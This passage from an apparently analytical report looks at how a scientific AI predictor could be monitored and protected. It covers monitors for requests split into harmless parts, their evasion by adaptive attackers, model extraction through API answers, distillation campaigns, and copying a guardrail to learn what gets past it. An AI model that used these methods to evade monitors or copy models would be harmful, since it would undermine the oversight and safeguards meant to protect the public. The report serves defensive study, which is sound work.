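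These are real improvements, but the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic increased, and a public service would have far more harmless traffic than the simulation. At an error rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them. Grouping by topic could also fail during an epidemic, when thousands of doctors and worried parents ask about the same virus.

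Six testers who knew how the system worked then spent two months attacking it, and the researchers used the testers' findings to improve it. The system also helped against disguised questions, because people who try to get past a safeguard tend to reuse variations of the same request. In both the 2025 and 2026 work, attackers who adapted to the monitoring could still make it less effective.

Each provider can monitor only the questions it receives, so if somebody divides an inquiry among several companies, no single log contains all of it. The companies could share their logs, but this would expose every customer's work to the provider's competitors. In a more limited scheme, each company would send an independent body a coded identifier for each verified user, the hazard concerned and the user's risk total. The body could add up each user's totals across companies and alert the companies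 when the sum became too high, without receiving the questions.

Even with this limited sharing, a scientist wrongly flagged by one company could lose access everywhere at once, so the independent body would need to offer a quick appeal. Adding totals from different companies would also miss answers that are dangerous only in combination, and no scheme of this kind covers open-weight models.

### Raising the alarm at the right moment

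A monitor can correctly flag a dangerous inquiry but do so too early or too late. Pramod and colleagues tested this with about 6,200 simulated transcripts, which included requests to an AI agent that had been split into parts. They counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent's first harmful step and before the harmful aim was completed. Each of the 17 monitor set-ups examined a single conversation, unlike the monitor that grouped requests across accounts.

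With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that judged only the current message caught 78% of the harmful requests divided into harmless questions, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%. But the second monitor raised its first alarm at the right time in only 17% of harmful transcripts. The set-up with the best timing, which first picked out suspicious passages and then scored them, did so in about 50%.

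Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. A scientist's preparatory questions can look exactly like a criminal's, so stopping an inquiry early may block legitimate research. With most of the models tested, even monitors designed to judge the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of transcripts in which the agent had refused the first harmful request. The researchers warn that good overall detection scores do not prove such monitors are ready to control real traffic.

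A scientific predictor takes no actions, so its owner would have to time an alarm by the answers it releases. The alarm should come after the questions have begun to form a dangerous pattern but before the model gives the answer that completes it, since the owner can't take an answer back.

None of these tests used a scientific predictor. Results could be better for a Scientist AI because its guardrail already estimates the harm from each answer, which may be a more useful signal than a general suspicion score. They could also be worse, since dangerous and ordinary biology can be harder to tell apart than the security tasks and everyday coding in the 2026 simulation. LawZero could test both possibilities with a harmless substitute, for example by hiding the solution to a puzzle among a few hundred genuine chemistry questions.

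### What the logs contain

All these defences depend on logs, which are also useful after an attack. Brown and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later recognised the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions, which it could do only because it had stored records. Logs also help an owner notice bulk querying by someone who wants to copy the model.

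However, a log of a scientist's questions to a predictor would be unusually revealing. Someone who asks how likely forty hypotheses are to be true leaves an ordered list of unpublished ideas, each with a probability. A rival laboratory could use the list to see where the work was heading and decide which approaches to skip. The model's owner could itself be a rival, such as an AI company that also develops drugs. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and a scientist with a good idea has more to lose from surveillance than most users.

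The logs can also be dangerous to the public. To recognise a divided inquiry, the owner has to store its parts where software can examine them together. If the owner fails to stop the inquiry, the log contains all the answers in one place, and a thief who takes it may not need the model. Limits on outgoing data offer little protection because the file is so small. At 1 megabit a second, twenty answers of 10,000 bytes each would take under two seconds to send, while a terabyte of weights would take three months.

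### How long to keep them and who may read them

An owner that deletes its logs after 30 days can't use them to detect an inquiry that lasts a year, but keeping them forever creates a growing archive of other people's ideas. US guidance asks companies that make DNA to order to keep their records for at least eight years, which seems long for the full text of scientists' questions. An owner could delete the text after a few months unless something had raised an alarm, and keep only the hazard category and risk total for longer. This would preserve the budget, but reviewers could no longer check the old estimates or see how old answers might combine with new ones.

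The law can also override a promise to delete query logs. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. An owner should therefore tell scientists what it stores and when a court or government could demand it, instead of just promising confidentiality.

Software can do the routine monitoring, so nobody needs to browse the logs. A person should be able to open a scientist's history only after an alarm, with a second person's approval and a permanent record of who read what. Staff who work on the owner's own research should have no access. The owner could also encrypt the logs and give part of the key to an independent body, so that neither could read them alone. The scientist should learn afterwards that someone has read their history, except during an active investigation, when a warning could help a suspect destroy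 evidence.

Companies that make DNA face a similar conflict, because an order can reveal what a customer is trying to invent. SecureDNA, a free screening service, lets a manufacturer check an order against a list of hazards without revealing the order. The manufacturer's software cuts the sequence into short, overlapping pieces and masks each one with a random number. Several servers, each with part of a secret key, transform the masked pieces without being able to read them. The software then removes the masks, which leaves a code for each piece, and sends the codes to a database of codes made the same way from hazardous sequences. A match reveals a hazard, but the database's operator can't read the rest of the order, and the manufacturer can't read the list of hazards.

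Private matching works for DNA because a sequence is an exact string of letters. The same question to a predictor can be worded in many ways, and the parts of a divided inquiry may not match anything on a list. Private matching could identify questions that name a listed toxin, but it could not detect when the answers to several harmless questions are hazardous in combination.

A secure enclave is more promising for that job. The owner could run the monitor and store the log inside one, so that staff would see alarms but not the questions. The monitor could then examine a whole query history, and scientists would need to trust the hardware and the approved software instead of every employee. But the owner could not tell from an alarm alone whether the user was a poisoner or a toxicologist. Someone would still have to read the questions, or the owner would have to cut off users based on a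 monitor that is often wrong.

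## Copying a model through its answers

Some customers send a model thousands of questions so they can train their own model on the answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied this practice, called model extraction, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. In model extraction, someone who can only question a model uses its answers to build a second model that closely matches it. Unlike stealing a weights file, this requires no break-in, because the owner allows the model to answer the questions.

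Extraction can recover a model exactly or partially, or produce a functional copy. In exact recovery, the copier works out the original weights or a set that behaves identically. In partial recovery, the copier obtains some of the weights or a fact about the model, such as its size. A functional copy is a different network with its own weights that gives much the same answers, and people usually make one by distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, so the technique is objectionable only when the copier lacks permission.

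### Probabilities and verdicts

How much a copier can learn from an answer depends on how many answers were possible. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. A probability given to three decimal places can take any of 1,001 values from 0.000 to 1.000, so it carries at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,001). An answer that the copier could have guessed carries almost no information.

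The textbook case is a logistic model, which multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds a constant and treats the total as log-odds. Suppose an engineering firm sells predictions of whether a concrete sample will crack. Its model has two inputs, the extra water in the mix (x₁) and the extra curing time (x₂), each measured from a standard recipe:

log-odds of cracking = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

A rival who knows the form of this equation but none of its three parameters can find them all with three questions.

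| Extra water | Extra curing time | Answer | Log-odds | Parameter found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | a = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 | b₁ = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.27 | −1 | b₂ = −1 |

The rival never needs to pay for another prediction, because it can calculate them itself. For example, a sample with three units of extra water and one of extra curing time has log-odds of 3 − 1 = 2, which is a probability of 0.88.

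Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a logistic model with d inputs has d + 1 parameters, so d + 1 answers are normally enough to recover them. They trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service and then copied them through the public interface. One copy took 650 questions and 70 seconds, and it matched the original on every input they tested.

Rounding makes the concrete model only slightly harder to copy. If the firm reports one decimal place, 0.73 becomes 0.7, and the log-odds the rival calculates fall from 1 to about 0.85. The 0.27 becomes 0.3, so the rival calculates the other coefficient as about −0.85. The rival's estimate for the wet sample is then 0.84 instead of 0.88, but the rival could remove much of this error by asking about other points.

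If the firm says only whether a sample is more likely than not to crack, the rival can still search for the boundary where the verdict changes, which here is wherever extra water equals extra curing time. But a model with coefficients of 2 and −2 would give the same verdict on every sample while putting the wet one's probability of cracking at 0.98, so the rival couldn't work out the right probabilities here from any number of verdicts. Tramèr and colleagues found that copies made from verdicts alone could match the original's verdicts on more than 99% of inputs, but took up to 100 times as many questions. Selling only verdicts is of limited use to the owner of a scientific predictor, because it would keep the calibrated probabilities from scientists as well as from copiers.

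### Why nobody recovers a large network this way

The three questions work because log-odds turn each answer into a simple linear equation. A large network has billions of unknowns, and the non-linear steps between its layers prevent anyone from solving for them this easily. Researchers have recovered some small networks almost exactly by changing an input slightly and measuring how the output moves. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this fails on language models partly because the input is text, and words can't be changed by the small amounts the method requires.

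By a rough estimate, recovering a large model's exact weights from its answers is far from practical. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits. If each answer is a single probability carrying 10 bits, a copier would need at least 800 billion answers to determine all the weights, unless the weights can be compressed. At a million answers a day, that would take about 2,200 years. Written explanations carry many more bits than a single probability, which lowers this minimum considerably, but there is no known way to recover a large model's weights from its explanations.

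Recovering part of a model is more realistic, and Carlini and colleagues did it with commercial models. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, it turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores, so the scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can count those ways, which gives the length of the internal list. Further algebra recovers the last layer itself, except for a transformation that the outputs don't determine.

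With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last layer of two of its small models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found only the length of the internal list, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI confirmed the lengths.

Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract precise information about the weights of a deployed language model, but they recovered only one layer. The equivalent layer holds just under 2% of the weights in LLaMA 7B and 0.4% in LLaMA 65B. The researchers saw no obvious way to extract a second layer and no immediate practical use for the first.

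The method relied on APIs that returned probabilities and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The method would not work directly on a predictor that returns one probability for each statement. But if users could submit thousands of statements against the same background text, they might be able to extract something similar, depending on how the network's last layer works.

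### The distillation disputes of 2026

Distillation avoids these mathematical obstacles because the copier doesn't need the original weights. In February 2026, American developers accused Chinese companies of using it to copy their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three laboratories, which had allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

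Anthropic next accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, sent on 10 June. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the letter alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts to extract Claude's responses between 22 April and 5 June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the number of exchanges as 28.8 million.

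The September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), made much larger claims and named seven companies. The figures below come from two press accounts of it, Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). The Alibaba figure covers some of the same period as the one in the June letter, so the two should not be added together.

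| Company | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | March and April |
| MiniMax | No figure | Not stated |
| SenseTime | No figure | Not stated |

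According to Anthropic, the Alibaba operators added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot allegedly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as the work of its Kimi model. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told those customers. Some of the material that reached Claude through such relays was sensitive, including, according to unwire.hk, working login details for a body connected to Russia's defence ministry.

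Others have made similar accusations. On 8 September three American security agencies published the advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. On 30 September *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale.

The accused companies have said little in reply. In *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, Liu (2026) reported for CNN in February that DeepSeek had yet to comment publicly on OpenAI's allegations. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In the newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and called the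 allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". After the September advisory, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused the United States of making groundless charges and told it to stop.

Tian is right that distillation is common, but the dispute is about permission, and he did not address the fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies in its February post from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. Outsiders cannot check this because the records are private. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it argues that the campaigns justify restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back several of its competitors. Two rival developers and three government agencies have now made similar accusations, so large-scale distillation likely took place. Their accusations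 are much weaker support for any particular number, since the agencies may have relied on the developers' evidence.

Computer Weekly notes that American developers face accusations of training their models on other people's work without permission. Those accusations affect how much sympathy the developers deserve, but not whether someone copied their models.

A count of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a copy has learned. Some of the relayed requests were ordinary customer business, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude for AI research as well as for training data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the disclosures do not show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

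### Why a predictor's answers make good training data

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, calls written reasoning a prime target for copiers in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), because it reflects how a model reaches its final answer. Companies usually hide the full reasoning of their language models, and most customers hardly miss it. Developers of scientific predictors are less able to hide explanation traces, because the traces are part of the product.

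Suppose a predictor answers a question about a new alloy and supports its answer with 20 intermediate statements, each with a probability. Someone copying the model receives 21 probabilities, up to about 210 bits at three decimal places, and also learns which 20 statements the Explainer selected as relevant. The answers need little cleaning, because a well-made predictor doesn't flatter the user or pad its replies.

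The copier would also avoid the hardest part of training a Scientist AI, which is working out from many claims how likely each one is to be true. Distilling the finished Predictor would provide those probabilities directly through its answers. If the original cost billions to train, an adequate copy that starts from an existing open-weight language model could cost a tiny fraction of that, though nobody can test this until a full-scale Predictor exists.

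### What each defence would cost

An owner can try to make each answer less useful to a copier, or limit how many answers a copier can collect. Rounding answers or adding noise to them is the first approach, but both make the predictions less accurate and so less useful to other users.

Rounding probabilities does little harm in the middle of the scale but a great deal at the ends. On a scale from 0 to 1, rounding to one decimal place makes a side effect with a probability of 0.1% and one with a probability of 4% both appear as 0. Rounding also makes it harder for a scientist to check an explanation trace. If an argument has ten independent steps and each has a probability of 96%, the chance that all ten hold is about 66%, but rounding raises each step to 100% and makes the whole argument appear certain.

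An owner could round the log-odds to the nearest 0.5 instead. The two side effects would then appear as about 0.09% and 4.7%, and rounding would change the odds in any answer by at most about 28%. That error is tolerable for many purposes, but the rounding probably wouldn't stop a copier. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments with small models, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from verdicts alone.

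Random noise has a similar weakness. If the owner adds fresh noise to every answer, a copier can repeat a question and average the answers. If the owner always adds the same noise to the same question, the copier can reword the question. Training on many answers also averages out much of the noise, whereas a scientist who asks a single question gets all of it.

Noise also damages calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor gives each statement in a group a probability of 90%, or log-odds of 2.20. If the owner adds 1 to the log-odds of half of them and subtracts 1 from the rest, the system reports 96% for the first half and 77% for the second. In each half, 90% of the statements turn out true, so both reported figures are wrong. Two laboratories that ask the same question in different words could also get different answers and not know whether the noise or the wording caused the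 difference.

Carlini and colleagues thought that adding enough noise would have stopped them from recovering the last layer, but warned that it could make a model less useful. Differential privacy, which statistical offices use to protect individuals, might in theory be a more principled way to protect a model's parameters, but Tramèr and colleagues left open how to apply it and how much noise it would take.

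Rate limits don't change the answers users receive. If Anthropic's figures are right, the Alibaba campaign averaged about 470 exchanges per account per day. With a limit of 100 a day, the same traffic would have needed about 16,400 accounts instead of 3,500. Getting the extra accounts is a modest obstacle for someone who can open them freely, but a serious one if the model's owner checks every user's identity.

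The limit does make the predictor harder to check. A scientist needs about 400 statements made at 80% probability to measure, to within roughly 4 percentage points, whether about 80% of them come true. Testing ten probability levels could take 4,000 questions, or 40 days at 100 a day. The owner could give auditors a larger allowance for a few weeks, since 4,000 answers are a tiny fraction of the millions in most of the alleged campaigns. The limit gives less protection against someone copying only a narrow part of what the model can do. Seventeen users asking 100 questions a day each could collect the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February in about three months, and nobody knows how many answers it would take to copy a predictor's knowledge of a single field.

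Hiding the explanation traces leaves the probabilities calibrated but makes them much harder to check, because scientists who cannot run the model need its reasons. It also protects less than it seems to, because a user could guess the intermediate statements and ask for the probability of each, though without the Explainer's help in finding the ones that matter. Hidden reasoning may also leak. According to Infobae, Anthropic's report alleges that Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all obtained Claude's reasoning despite its protections. An owner could show full traces to vetted users and short summaries to everyone else, so that at least some people could check the argument.

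The remaining defence is to detect bulk querying in the logs, which does not affect calibration. The usual signs, which Anthropic looks for, are huge volume, repetitive questions and a narrow focus on whatever is most useful for training. Much honest science also shows these signs. A laboratory that screens 50,000 compounds sends 50,000 nearly identical questions about one property. It could register the project in advance so that the model's owner expects the traffic, but someone trying to copy the model could also register a plausible project.

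Detection also often comes late. Anthropic says it noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but by then the campaign had generated millions of exchanges. Carlini and colleagues add that people can often evade systems designed to recognise suspicious queries. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so there would have been no SenseTime account for Anthropic to find. A good defence can still limit what a copier gets. Infobae reports that Zhipu first went after the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, then turned to the older Opus 4.6 when Fable proved harder to exploit.

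An owner who wants scientists to trust a predictor should probably limit the number of answers it gives rather than alter its probabilities. Identity checks, a limit for each project and a larger allowance for auditors would inconvenience some honest users, but every answer would still report the model's actual probabilities. These controls would make copying the whole model slow and expensive. It would be much harder to stop people with real jobs and plausible projects from copying a narrow part of what it can do.

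### How faithful a copy would be

Carlini and colleagues distinguish a copy's accuracy from its fidelity. An accurate copy performs as well as the original in some field, while a faithful one gives the original's answer to every question, even when that answer is wrong. Most copiers would be content with accuracy in the field they care about.

Copies tend to be weakest on unusual questions. Tramèr and colleagues copied neural networks of around a thousand weights each, tiny by today's standards, using an average of 108,200 questions per network. The copies disagreed with the originals on 0.84% of inputs that resembled the training data and on 1.76% of inputs drawn from the full possible range. Both rates are low, but the second is about twice the first. Much of a scientific predictor's value would lie in its answers about things nobody has tried. A copy is most likely to get those answers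 wrong, and errors there are also the hardest for its holder to notice.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models in government cyber tests, which is some indirect evidence that distillation has not closed the gap between language models. This could mean that distillation works poorly for difficult skills, or that Claude's safeguards kept the relevant answers out of the training data. A copier also has to keep collecting answers as new models come out. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

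The copy could also be less well calibrated than the original. If it was trained on exact probabilities, it should be reasonably well calibrated on questions like those in its training data. On other questions its answers would be guesses, and it could assign them high probabilities. The copier can compare the two models on new questions while the original is available, but after losing access they would need experiments to find out where the copy is wrong.

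### What happens to the guardrail

The Scientist AI's guardrail is separate code, so a functional copy would not include it. Anthropic says in its February post that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original. It offers no test of this, but the claim is plausible. A copy of a chat model might learn some of its refusals, since they appear among its answers, if the copier didn't remove them. But a copy of a predictor could not learn when to withhold an answer, because the released answers contain only probabilities and reasons.

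Yet the guardrail does restrict what a copier can collect, because unlike a thief with the weights, the copier receives no prediction when an answer is classified as too dangerous. Withholding these answers has the same effect on the copy as leaving hazardous material out of its training data, and the same limits. A copier whose account has a looser threshold can collect more of them. Vetting therefore matters even for users who never ask a dangerous question themselves, because the answers they collect could be used to train a model that anyone can query.

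A copier can also learn from withheld answers, since each one means that the estimated harm exceeded the threshold. With enough of these refusals, someone could train a rough model of the guardrail. Tramèr and colleagues warned that people copy spam filters and similar detectors to find out what will get past them. A copy of the guardrail could serve the same purpose, although it would be less reliable if the real guardrail's decisions also depended on who was asking.

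A distilled copy could also be worse than a stolen file in one respect, because it might have goals of its own. The stolen Predictor has none until somebody retrains it. The cheapest way to make a functional copy is to start from an ordinary language model, whose training may already have given it goals that nobody chose. Teaching that model to imitate a predictor's answers would not necessarily remove those goals. The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues would not apply to the copy, because it depends on how the Predictor was trained and not only on what it answers. The copy could answer like a disinterested predictor on every question anyone has thought to test and still have goals.

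## Publishing a theory while withholding the model

An owner worried about misuse and copying could stop letting outsiders query the model and publish findings from it instead. Its staff would query the model privately and write up the results as ordinary papers, which outsiders could use without the weights or an account. How safe and useful this is depends on what the papers contain.

### Theories, inference and predictions

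A theory is a compact account of causes that people can read. Inference applies the theory to a particular case, and a prediction is the answer for that case. The history of tide prediction shows that access to each can differ. In 1687 Newton published the theory, which explains tides by the pull of the Moon and the Sun on the oceans. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, built a machine of wheels and pulleys that calculated a port's tides from past measurements. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, similar machines in Liverpool calculated the tides for the invasion beaches. By then anyone could read the theory, but few institutes had a machine, and the predictions for those beaches were a military secret.

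The 2025 design for a Scientist AI has a world model, which proposes theories and weighs them, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that describing how the world works takes far less information than answering questions about it. The nine rules of Go, for example, fit on a page of code, but playing the game well takes a large neural network. Similarly, a theory may include the rule that rain wets grass, but working out whether wet grass means it rained requires considering sprinklers, melted snow and every other possible cause. Bengio and colleagues add that human theories explain data well mostly when people combine them with tools such as simulators.

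A paper that presents only one theory can also mislead readers about risk by leaving out the alternatives. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a theory that predicts a 2% chance of a bridge bearing failing each winter, and 40% to a theory that predicts a 30% chance. The model's estimate is the weighted average, about 13%. An engineer who read only about the more probable theory would estimate 2%. A model owner that publishes theories should therefore include the serious alternatives and their probabilities.

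### What readers can do with a theory

If a predictor produces a theory of how a fungus overcomes the defences of wheat, there is a good case for publishing the theory and keeping the model private. A panel can spend a month reviewing one theory, while a guardrail on the model has to screen perhaps a million answers a day. Plant breeders everywhere could read the paper for free, including those who would have failed the owner's vetting for access to the model. Unlike the model, the paper could not be used to get answers about a different fungus.

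But readers may have their own AI models that can work out what the theory implies. A breeder or a saboteur could give the paper to an open-weight language model and ask about barley. The answers would probably be worse than the predictor's, but the predictor's guardrail wouldn't apply to them.

Published theories could also help someone train a rival predictor. Bengio and colleagues plan to train the inference machine on artificial examples generated by the world model. In principle, the inference machine could learn from these examples alone, and its accuracy would then depend on computing power rather than the supply of real data. AlphaGo surpassed human players at Go after improving through practice on games generated from the rules. Someone with enough published theories could try the same method in science. They would have to supply the computing power, but the theories would give them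 what the original owner had to extract from experiments.

One paper on a wheat fungus would support only a very narrow predictor, but a thousand papers across biology might support a broad one. Nobody has trained a predictor from such papers, so it is unclear how many theories it would take. The cost of computing may deter most people, but an owner that reviews each paper separately would never have to consider the risk from the whole collection.

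Some of the theories a model produces may themselves be models. Where no compact explanation exists, Bengio and colleagues would, as a last resort, let the world model specify the parameters of a specialised predictor. Publishing those parameters would amount to releasing a small open-weight model. An owner should therefore apply its model release rules to anything that can be run to produce new answers, even if it is published as a paper.

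A published theory also benefits some people less than others. A breeder with no simulator or field station may learn little from an account of fungal proteins. A table predicting how well 500 local wheat varieties will resist the fungus would be more useful, and the model's owner could publish it without letting anyone put other questions to the model. DeepMind took this approach in its early release of predicted coronavirus protein structures. The owner would still have to be careful how much it published, because large tables of predictions are good data for training a copy of the model.

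### When the theory is the hazard

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a dangerous possibility that is already public.

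A theory is compact and general, which makes it a likely idea hazard. Removing the numbers from a paper does little good if the danger lies in its central claim. Single predictions can be hazardous for the same reason. Bostrom notes that demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to try it. If a trusted predictor gives a 97% probability that a certain kind of weapon would work, that prediction can provide much of the same encouragement even if no one has built the weapon.

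Physicists faced this problem after the discovery of fission became public in January 1939. Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep quiet about whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, and Szilard and Enrico Fermi then published theirs. In 1940 American scientists set up a committee to review uranium papers before journals printed them, and it held many back.

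The idea of a bomb was already circulating, but the physicists could still protect their data. At Szilard's urging, Fermi kept private his measurements showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians still argue about how much the error mattered. The secrecy also inadvertently alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

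The owner of a predictor could likewise reveal what it is withholding. If it published theories about 19 of 20 related fungi, anyone could see which one was missing. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary infers that the hidden idea is valuable. The owner could hide the gap by also withholding some harmless papers, but scientists would then lose those results only for the sake of concealment.

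By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for people. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the teams to publish their general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year.

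Board members thought the revised papers would be less useful for misuse than they had feared, and more useful to people watching for dangerous strains in nature. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. The board was consulted after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his at a conference. A predictor's owner could review a result much earlier, before any outsider knew of it, which would make withholding far more effective and much harder for outsiders to challenge.

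### Papers that are harmless one at a time

Two papers that are safe separately can together imply something unsafe, just as a series of harmless answers can. The best-known example of separate papers yielding a new conclusion is benign. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, noticed that one group of papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, while another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, had unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson, who had no medical training, proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support.

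A panel checking for harmful conclusions of this kind would soon have too much to read. A batch of 400 theories contains 79,800 pairs, which would take one person between six and seven working years to review at ten minutes a pair. It also contains more than 10 million groups of three. Reviewers also tend to know one field, but Bostrom points out that someone designing a biological weapon would draw on virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry.

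The owner could search for dangerous combinations of papers by asking the predictor how likely a harm would be if the owner published a given set, and how likely if it published none. People would then need to examine only the worst cases. This search might catch much that a human panel would miss, but it would also miss dangers that the predictor fails to recognize. It also couldn't cover papers that others publish later, which might complete a dangerous argument.

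### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. It said it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date.

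Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. A company representative estimated that OpenAI released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

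The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign in one had invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, hypotheses and a citation, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI said its own audit found the mistake, while Infobae credits outside experts. The episode shows how one error can spread through related papers. A false theory about wheat fungus could spread in the same way, and testing it in a field trial would take much longer than checking a sign.

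Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports very different responses from mathematicians. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and thought seven were notable. Only one of the 30 had a formally verified proof.

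Much of the criticism concerns the burden on readers. OpenAI's summary of the collection runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "not a demonstration of science, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

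Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. The company had been more careful two months earlier, when it said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, and took responsibility for their correctness. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of those results but did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on and failed to solve. In October it did give the number of problems attempted. Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems too, since a list of successes gives a poor idea of how often the model fails.

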